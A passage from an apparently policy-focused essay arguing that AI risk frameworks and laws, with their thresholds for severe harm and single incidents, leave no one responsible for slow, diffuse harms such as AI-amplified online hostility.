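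The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, has no category for online hostility either. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Manipulation and harmful AI-made content, such as fake sexual images, come under malicious use. The systemic risks it discusses are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. A deliberate hate campaign would fit under malicious use, but hostility that grows from many ordinary uses of AI by people who mean no harm has no obvious place in these categories.

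### Who answers for slow harms

Each of these tests has a sensible purpose, but each also leaves something out.

| Test | Purpose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths or large losses | Keeps attention on the worst disasters | Small harms from many systems that add up |
| A single incident | Makes it clear what a developer has to report | Long campaigns and gradual decline |
| A measurable capability | Lets developers test a model before release | Harm that depends mostly on platforms and politics |
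| Net new harm | Separates AI's contribution from older problems | Old problems that AI makes more common |
| Sudden or irremediable harm | Identifies dangers that need preparation in advance | Slow damage that people could still repair |

The gaps matter most when many companies contribute to the same harm. Suppose 30 AI systems each did $10 billion of damage over ten years, in thousands of small incidents. The $300 billion total would be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but no single system would come close. No single incident would reach California's $1 billion threshold either, so every developer could truthfully report that its own model posed no catastrophic risk.

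GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. Building on these frameworks is practical because developers already know how to apply their tests. But a company can reasonably leave out a harm that it cannot prevent alone, because governments or other companies may be better placed to deal with it. If a legislature copies the same limits, there may be nobody responsible for preventing that harm.

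Several groups each deal with part of the problem. Developers can ban users who generate threats, platforms control ranking and moderation, and the police can investigate individual threats. US federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but since May 2026 platforms have had to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

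None of these groups is responsible for checking whether years of hostility are making a whole society less able to handle an emergency. The monitoring systems that Kasirzadeh proposes could do this, but they would need data from both developers and platforms. A developer can see what its users ask a model to write but often not where they post it, and platforms may not know whether a person or a machine wrote the abuse they see.
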